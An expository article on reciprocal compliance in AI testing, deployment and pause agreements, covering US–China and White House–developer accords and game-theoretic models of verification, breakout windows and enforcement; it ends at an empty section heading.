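# Reciprocal compliance in bilateral agreements on AI testing and deployment

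## What reciprocal compliance is and which AI agreements it concerns

Rival governments and rival companies have begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). They promise to test their systems for dangers and tell each other what they find, or not to build or use some systems. These agreements often depend on reciprocal compliance, which means that each side keeps its obligations on condition that the other does the same. The practice is much older than AI. Armies have exchanged prisoners and nuclear powers have capped their arsenals on the same condition.

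A recent case dates from November 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that the two had agreed to keep a human involved in launching any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments' written statements after the talks did not mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

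Each government may keep such a promise partly for its own reasons. No government wants its own weapons to start a war that nobody ordered, and one that keeps a person in the chain of command for that reason will do so whatever its rival does. This compliance is not reciprocal. The rival's conduct starts to matter when keeping the promise puts a government at a disadvantage, which here is slower decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. In a war, a side whose officers stop to approve each decision could be slower than a side whose officers do not, so it would want to know whether the enemy's officers were still stopping too.

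A trade truce from the year before included this condition. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, China suspended its export controls on rare earths for one year, according to AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025). The United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, along with an investigation of Chinese shipbuilding that had led both countries to charge port fees on each other's ships. China was to lift its countermeasures once the United States had acted. Each side could see whether the other had acted, and could reverse its own step if the other had not.

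### Testing agreements, deployment limits and development limits

Promises about AI mostly concern frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run them). The promises come in three kinds.

In a testing agreement, two sides agree to test AI models for dangers, jointly or under shared rules, and to tell each other the results. Washington and Beijing have gone part of the way to one. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But two laboratories can share a test protocol without learning how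 each other's models performed on it, so exchanging methods falls short of exchanging results.

A deployment limit is a promise not to release an AI system or not to use it for a stated purpose. The Shenzhen understanding is a deployment limit. It leaves both countries free to train whatever models they like, and Bessent stressed that the competition for AI supremacy would continue.

A development limit is a promise to slow or stop the training of more capable models, and a pause is the strictest form. A milder form is pacing, in which developers advance AI capability more slowly than they could so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the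 economist Li Gan (2026), uses the example of Plan A, a pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

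### Who the parties are

No higher court or police force enforces agreements between two states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions. Each state therefore has to enforce an agreement through what it can do to the other.

If two AI developers signed a contract to test each other's models, either could sue over a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, and both published the findings. But competition rules in many countries restrict agreements between rivals to hold products back.

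A state and a developer do not bargain as equals, because the state can write laws that bind the developer. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four commitments: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board oversight committee. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law. The reported terms do not include anything that the companies receive in return. They may have signed in exchange for lighter regulation, since Trump, who has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. If so, the government's side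 of the exchange is to refrain from passing a law.

### Breach, suspension, renegotiation and withdrawal

Suppose two governments agree to send each other the results of every safety test on a frontier model within thirty days. If one hides a bad result, it commits a breach, meaning it fails to do what the agreement requires. If the other finds out and stops sending its own results until the missing one arrives, that is suspension, meaning it has stopped performing some or all of its obligations while the agreement formally remains in force. If the two then agree to extend the deadline to sixty days because thirty was too short for both, they have renegotiated. If one announces that it will no longer take part at all, and its obligations end, it has withdrawn.

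A government that withdraws openly gives the other side a chance to prepare, unlike one that cheats in secret. Suspension is the usual way to reciprocate, because it answers a breach in kind and the injured side can reverse it as soon as the other complies again.

Real cases can be hard to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government-backed body, tests models before release under arrangements with the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving the institute access first. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report recounted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This most resembles a suspension for particular models. It is hard to call it a breach, because no published obligation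 covered those models. Nor was it a withdrawal, since the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the Mythos release that the institute still had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. It also had little to do with reciprocity, since the reports do not accuse Britain of breaking any promise and the pressure came from a third party, the White House.

The parties to the White House accord have already changed it by consent, without anyone having broken it. Its September text had no dates, so in December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

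### Verification and enforcement

Verification is how one side checks that the other is keeping the agreement, while enforcement imposes consequences for a breach once it is discovered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the two as separate subjects and does not cover enforcement.

An agreement can include verification or enforcement without including both. The White House accord provides a little verification, through the external auditors, but no enforcement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the text contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Neither government has disclosed any verification or enforcement provisions in the Shenzhen understanding.

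Good verification can still fail if it is slow. A breakout is a secret breach meant to win a lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time a side has to detect a breakout and act before the lead is lost. Suppose a secret programme needs twelve months to overtake a rival that has paused. If inspectors find it in month four, the rival can restart its own work and stay ahead. If they find it in month thirteen, the programme has already overtaken the rival. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a given act of cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

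### The prisoner's dilemma and the meaning of "stakes"

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to show why rivals fail to restrain themselves. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept silent.

Gan considers two countries in this position. Each chooses whether to pause or advance its AI development, and each outcome has a value for each country, in arbitrary units.

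| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A pauses | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| Country A advances | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

The temptation payoff, for advancing while the other side pauses, is 3.2. Each side gets 2.5 if both cooperate by pausing, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. A therefore does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

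The four numbers come from a small calculation. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control a further 4. The countries split control evenly unless one of them gets ahead alone, in which case it takes everything. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

- temptation is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
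- cooperation is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- mutual racing is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- being left behind is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan calls these inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dilemma itself depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

A country's stakes are its values for these four numbers. Signing an agreement fixes what each side must do, but the stakes can still change. Suppose that after signing, a government comes to think that the next generation of models will decide a war, and the value of control doubles from 4 to 8. Gan's formulas then give 6.4 for temptation, 4.3 for cooperation and 2.2 for mutual racing. The extra gain from cheating, which is temptation minus cooperation, triples from 0.7 to 2.1.

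Progress in safety research can also weaken an agreement. If it cut the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race from 40 to 20 percent, mutual racing would be worth 1.6, and the gain from cooperating instead would shrink from 1.5 to 0.9.

Greater fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect and, if strong enough, changes the game. With Gan's other figures held fixed, a lone advance is worth less than a joint pause once its chance of catastrophe passes 34 percent. A country would then prefer to pause if it were sure its rival would, and would race only for fear that the rival was racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous a lone advance would be may therefore disagree about which game they are playing, and the one that sees a prisoner's dilemma has the stronger motive to cheat. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation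 can last if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future results.

### Why findings about a pause do not carry over by themselves

Gan's table describes a pause, and most research on AI agreements also concerns development limits. Scher and Thiergart examine three policy goals. Two of them, locating compute and checking that known compute is not running a large training run, serve a development limit. Only the third, confirming that a model evaluation is authentic, belongs to a testing agreement. Scher and Thiergart grant that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development and deployment directly, but they use the size of training runs as a proxy because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify more.

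The stand-in suits a development limit because a large training run needs a great many chips, and inspectors can count chips. A government may be able to break a testing agreement just by withholding a file. It also gains something different than it would by breaking a development limit, because hiding a bad test result does not itself create a lead, though it may conceal one. A developer that lets a rival examine a model also risks exposing it. Scher and Thiergart discuss hardware that would run only code both sides had approved, and warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

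Some deployment limits are easier to monitor than others. A prohibited public release would be obvious, but outsiders may never learn whether an officer or a program approved a strike, and Scher and Thiergart rate monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult. An argument that inspections can sustain a pause therefore applies to a testing or deployment agreement only if a breach would be about as visible, and about as tempting, as breaking a pause. That has to be argued for each agreement separately.

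## When reciprocity sustains an agreement: the general theory

Two countries that face a prisoner's dilemma once will both advance. Rivals usually meet again, though, and a government that cheats this year may suffer for it next year. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and remember what happened before.

### The condition for compliance

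Suppose the two countries in Gan's table choose every year whether to pause or advance, instead of only once as in Gan's own model. The temptation payoff T is 3.2, the cooperation payoff C is 2.5 and the mutual racing payoff R is 1.0. Both countries follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which each pauses until either one advances, and then both advance forever.

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a government gives the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff in two years counts as 0.81. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. If a government's δ would be 0.9 from impatience alone, but it sees a 60 percent chance of the agreement surviving the next election, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

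The condition for compliance follows in four steps:

1. Complying for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating now is worth T this year and R in every later year, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ).
3. Complying is therefore at least as good when C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a cheater gains for one year, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the race begins. With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A government that cares about next year at least a third as much as this year will comply.

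Slow detection raises the threshold. If the other side takes n years to discover the cheating, the cheater collects T in each of those years, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). A government needs a δ of at least 0.56 if discovery takes two years and 0.75 if it takes four. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition, including a detection lag, for treaties between states.

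Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to advance, both will, however much they value the future. The condition also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Fearon points out that this assumption can fail in a civil war, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may permanently cripple its opponents. An AI breakout that won a permanent lead would have the same effect. The cheater would collect T forever, and since T is larger than C, no value of δ would deter it.

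### How a change in stakes ends a bargain

Suppose one country, A, comes to believe that a lone lead in AI is worth more than it had thought, so its T rises from 3.2 to 5. Its threshold then rises to 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

If A's δ is 0.5, complying is worth 2.5/0.5 = 5.0 to A. Before the change, cheating was worth 3.2 + 1.0 = 4.2, so A complied. After it, cheating is worth 5 + 1.0 = 6.0. A is as patient as before and nobody has broken the agreement, but A would now do better by breaking it.

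If the other country, B, learns of the change, it will expect A to advance. B would get 0.6 from pausing alone and 1.0 from racing, so it may breach the agreement by advancing first, even though its own stakes have not changed. A has a reason to hide the change, because it gets 5 only if B is still pausing.

The two parties could also renegotiate. If δ is 0.5, A would comply again if new terms raised its yearly payoff from cooperating to 3.0.

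Some changes in stakes raise the threshold less. When the value of strategic control doubles in Gan's formulas, the payoffs from cooperation, mutual racing and cheating all rise, and the threshold increases only to 0.5. Safety research that halves the danger of a two-sided race doesn't make cheating more tempting, but it raises the threshold to 0.44 because it makes the punishment less severe.

### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

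A player using a grim trigger never cooperates again after the other player cheats. The best-known alternative is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another, and tit-for-tat won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) attributes its success to four traits: it never cheats first, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing.

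Forgiveness reduces the loss from cheating. Against tit-for-tat, a country can cheat for one year, pause alone the next year while the other side retaliates, and then return to mutual compliance. With Gan's payoffs it gains 0.7 and then loses 1.9 (the difference between 2.5 and 0.6), so tit-for-tat deters this if δ is at least 0.37. If T rises to 5, the gain is 2.5 and the loss is still 1.9. Tit-for-tat then cannot sustain the agreement at any δ, although a grim trigger still could.

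Tit-for-tat also works badly when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose A's inspectors mistake ordinary work for a breach, and A advances for a year in reply. The next year, B copies A's advance, while A goes back to pausing because B had paused. The two then take turns retaliating, and each averages 1.9 a year instead of 2.5. If a second false alarm occurs during this cycle, both end up advancing in the same year, and each then copies the other's advance forever. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm ends the agreement. If inspectors raised one every twenty years on average, an agreement would last about twenty years, even if nobody cheated.

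Game theorists have proposed more forgiving strategies for noisy settings like this. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row. Generous tit-for-tat randomly ignores a share of apparent breaches. With Gan's original payoffs, a country that values next year as much as this one will not cheat if the chance of retaliation is at least 37 percent (0.7/1.9), so its rival can overlook up to 63 percent of apparent breaches. The rival can overlook fewer when the stakes are higher, only 21 percent if T is 4.

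Under contrite tit-for-tat, a side that breaks the agreement by accident accepts the other side's retaliation and does not retaliate in turn. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that both generosity and contrition worked well when players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. But contrition requires the offender to know that it has done something wrong, so a side that inspectors have wrongly accused would have no reason to accept the retaliation.

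A government can also be too forgiving. NIPP (2026), a national security think tank, charges that the US government is reluctant to confront opponents over non-compliance because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after the other side has stopped. An opponent that expects this has little reason to comply.

### End dates and unequal sides

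If both sides know which round will be the last, neither can be punished later for cheating in it. Since both will cheat in the last round, neither can be punished there for cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon gives this argument little practical weight because it no longer holds if the assumptions change slightly, for example if the two sides are unsure which round is last. Still, a pause with a fixed restart date, like the one in Plan A, would be weakest shortly before the restart, when a cheater would lose little if the other side ended it.

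Each side must meet the condition separately. Suppose A is strong enough that mutual racing gives it 2.0 a year instead of 1.0. Its threshold rises to 0.7/1.2, or 0.58, while B's stays at 0.32. If both have a δ of 0.5, A will cheat and the agreement fails. If new terms moved 0.3 a year from B to A, A's threshold would fall to 0.33 and B's would rise to 0.45, and both would comply.

The same is true in Fearon's model, where a state is more powerful on an issue if it loses less from having no agreement. Even-handed terms are easiest to enforce when the two states are equally powerful, but when one is stronger, the only enforceable terms may be those that favour it. The weaker state will accept them because it has more to lose without a deal.

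### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

These models assume one of the two kinds of reciprocity that the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value. In diffuse reciprocity, partners do not keep strict accounts and behave well towards one another out of a wider sense of obligation.

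Specific and diffuse reciprocity lead to different expectations after a breach. Suppose two governments exchange AI test results and one holds a result back. Under specific reciprocity, the other would soon hold back a comparable result, and the exchange would resume once the first had delivered. Under diffuse reciprocity, the other would keep sending results and trust its partner to make up the shortfall later.

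But if the injured side concludes that its partner no longer accepts the obligation at all, the damage may spread well beyond the original exchange. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system that no treaty forbade, the United States would have responded with a system of its own or some other suitable move. Building one in breach of a treaty, they argue, would have brought a hostile reaction across the board.

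The Busan trade truce is an example of specific reciprocity, which rivals can use without trusting each other. Like tit-for-tat, specific reciprocity is vulnerable to false alarms, because partners who respond to every apparent breach will also respond when no breach occurred.

### A long future makes for harder bargaining

A high δ helps both sides keep an agreement, but Fearon argues that rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades may still find one hard to reach. Two states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more each stands to gain from better terms, and the longer each will hold out for them.

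In Fearon's model there are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and both suffer losses until one gives in. The more they value the future, the longer they wait. In one of his examples, the extra gain a state gets from its preferred deal is 20 percent of what it would gain from the other deal over having none, and the states discount the future at 10 percent a year. In the model's slowest outcome, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is a year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years.

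Fearon's evidence includes the Kennedy Round of trade talks, in which the parties made the decisive concessions only in 1967, as the US negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. He also interprets the early Cold War arms race as partly a contest over which side could hold out longer for better terms.

Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. He concedes that bargaining theory gives no definite answer if states can propose any compromise. He also offers no systematic test, because it is hard to measure how much a government values the future. If he is right, a temporary AI pause should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, though its end date would make it harder to enforce.

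### The compliance debate of the 1990s

In the repeated game, states keep agreements because they fear retaliation. Scholars of international law and politics disagreed in the 1990s about how often real states comply for that reason.

Chayes and Chayes think states generally tend to comply, but they call this a working assumption and say nobody can verify the overall level of compliance. They quote the lawyer Louis Henkin's often-repeated remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and note that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it. They point out that Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score its compliance.

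Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to expect states to comply with their treaties. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing costs and benefits each time. States negotiate treaties at length, so the terms tend to reflect their interests. And officials feel that law binds them. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, limited capacity or events outside its control, and they would rather help the state comply than punish it. But they accept that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed significantly. A sharp rise in the value of leading in AI would be such a change.

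Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, grant that the findings of high compliance are largely correct but dispute what follows from them. They compare treaties to school concerts, where an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than a well-rehearsed one because it has switched to easier pieces. They argue that states likewise mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so they gain almost nothing by cheating and enforcement hardly matters.

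Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the distance between what a treaty requires and what a state would otherwise have done, and they argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can support a 5 percent cut, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures illustrate the argument but do not prove that deep treaties fail without enforcement. Downs and colleagues claim that there is very little evidence of deep treaties succeeding without it.

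If two governments would have kept people, not AI, in charge of launching military operations anyway, their compliance with a promise to do so is weak evidence that they would keep an AI pause, which would require each to give up a possible lead.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Reciprocity depends on each side knowing what the other has done, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection can itself make an agreement impossible. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and the other can monitor it and respond with an arms build-up or an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is good enough to deter the first state from cheating without revealing so much that the second would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspection revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the two could always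 reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The main results are the same in an extension that lets both states arm.

They test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could see them in the docks. The powers did not agree to limit air or land forces. Civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use, so such limits would have required intrusive inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted that Britain could honour its promise to defend the French.

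Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. To prove that it was complying, Iraq would have had to open the office and the palaces to inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections, American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In repeated-game terms, this was a false alarm caused by secrecy about Saddam's security.

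The third period is the Cold War, when the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count without entering each other's territory. The arms races of the three periods account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect each state and report only whether it was complying, though each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the third party. Better remote sensing and more open societies would also help. They expect the trade-off to be worse where the restricted item is small, resembles civilian goods or is kept near other secrets, and they think cyber weapons would be harder to limit than warships. AI models look more like cyber weapons in this respect, because they are files and the chips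 that run them also serve ordinary customers.

Other scholars put less weight on inspection. Two decades earlier, Fearon had concluded that monitoring was a real obstacle to arms control in the 1950s, but a smaller one than disagreement over terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, and then how they would verify a deal. The threshold formula supports this order. If a government values mutual racing at least as highly as mutual restraint, (T − C)/(T − R) is 1 or more. Since δ is always below 1, that government will not comply however good the inspections are.

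## Formal models of mutual restraint in AI

Retaliation can deter a breakout only if it comes in time. Gan, whose payoffs the last two sections used, calculates how many months a country would have in which to respond if its rival secretly restarted during a pause, and whether both countries would pay for the inspections needed to discover the restart.

### Why a pause gives less warning as it goes on

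Gan considers a leader and a follower six months behind, both working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn.

If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need more than six months to catch up. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculates that, for this to hold, the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. In a simpler version of the model, a follower that got 94 percent of its progress from diffusion would take three times its lag to catch up, and one that got 58 percent would take one and a half times its lag.

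Now suppose both countries pause work on more capable models but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years the follower has 16 times the compute and could do its own research four times as fast. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would catch the frozen leader in 12 months. If it restarted after one year it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74 months.

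An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country had built a better model in the meantime.

### When both sides will pay for enough inspection

Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep the agreement going at a given date. The countries first settle how much monitoring to buy, *m*, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if one existed. Each country pays *η* per unit of monitoring, then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors catch a country cheating within the response window of *w* months, the other country ends its pause and both get the racing payoff R. Otherwise the cheating country gets the temptation payoff T.

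The condition for an agreement follows in four steps, where C is the cooperation payoff, as before:

1. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw).
2. Cheating does not pay if e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R is no more than C.
3. Rearranging, *m* must be at least ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / *w*.
4. Each country will sign only if restraint, after paying for monitoring, is worth at least as much as racing. So *m* can be at most (C − R)/*η*.

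An agreement is possible only while the minimum in step 3 is no higher than the maximum in step 4. With the payoffs from the earlier table (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0), the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets the unit cost at 27, so the most that either country will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The two limits meet when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, when the agreement ends.

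| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout. But paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing, so both would rather race.

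### Why a 32 percent chance of detection is enough

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout within the window, and at the start of the pause they would take 31 months on average to find one. Cheating still brings no expected gain, because getting caught subtracts 1.5 from the payoff of complying, while success adds only 0.7. A 32 percent chance of the loss therefore cancels a 68 percent chance of the gain. The repeated game's threshold was also 0.32, because both figures equal (T − C)/(T − R).

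A country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement therefore protects a country only if that country has judged the other's payoffs correctly. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would buy. Even on the first day, the most monitoring both countries would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of detection.

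Gan's formulas also show how the agreement can fail when one side's stakes change. Suppose only the follower doubles the value it places on strategic control, from 4 to 8. Deterring it at the start of the pause then takes 0.058 findings a month. The follower would pay for up to 0.078, because restraint is also worth more to it, but the leader's gains are unchanged and it would still pay for only 0.056. The agreement fails at once unless the follower covers part of the leader's bill, in which case it lasts about five months. If both countries doubled their valuations, both would pay for more monitoring and the agreement would last until about month 11.

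### What moves the date

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
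| The leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

The calculation stops applying at 31.8 (second row) because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and from that point on the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed.

Monitoring could also become more expensive during a pause, whereas Gan holds its cost fixed. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect rivals' threats to sabotage each other's AI projects to work as a deterrent only for a time, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers push past the frontier without large data centres. Smaller sites would also be harder for inspectors to find.

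Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. If the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs falls by the same proportion, the value of restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and a window of 5.44 months is then enough for the countries. The benefit would disappear if verifying the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

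The commitment lapses if either side cheats, so it leaves a race as dangerous as before. Research that halved the danger of a race would weaken this agreement too. The countries would then need a window of about 17 months, but they never have more than 12.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and the agreement could begin. If the rivals are also equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead on the first day, and whether an agreement is possible depends on how long a lead it needs for a decisive advantage. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if it needs 12 months, but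 no agreement is possible if six months are enough.

The threat to restart must also be believable. After catching the other side cheating, a country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. But Gan's simulation, which draws on the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes racing far more dangerous than these payoffs imply, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both race from the start. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting, so no amount of inspection would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe from a race to 28 percent, the threat is believable from the first day, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

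The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during a pause could make progress very fast once the agreement ends. In a companion paper about a single laboratory, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan finds that this faster progress can reduce the total danger, because the laboratory spends less time at each of the later, riskier stages. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the overall risk if it begins before month 12.8 and raises it if it begins later. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of training a stronger model rises only in proportion to speed.

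### What the result depends on

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the end date of month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose, including invented values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Some other inputs hardly affect the date. For example, if the full-speed run to the final level of capability takes 36 months instead of 18, the agreement ends at month 19.1.

Gan calculates only the follower's window and assumes the leader's stays at 12 months, but a leader that cheats would also benefit from growing compute. If its breakout became decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would end at month 12.4. If the leader had to complete the whole run, the agreement would still end at month 18.9.

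The cost of 27 covers only the resources spent on inspection, not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement, so adding a modest amount for exposed secrets could also rule one out. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

As in the repeated game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the condition holds, so two governments could pay for inspections and both still cheat. Gan analyses one decision at a time but notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier.

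The most serious qualification to Gan's result is that it applies only where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it before either side finishes. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the frozen leader, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout fails and the leader has much less to fear than the shrinking window suggests.

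### Two firms that share a disaster

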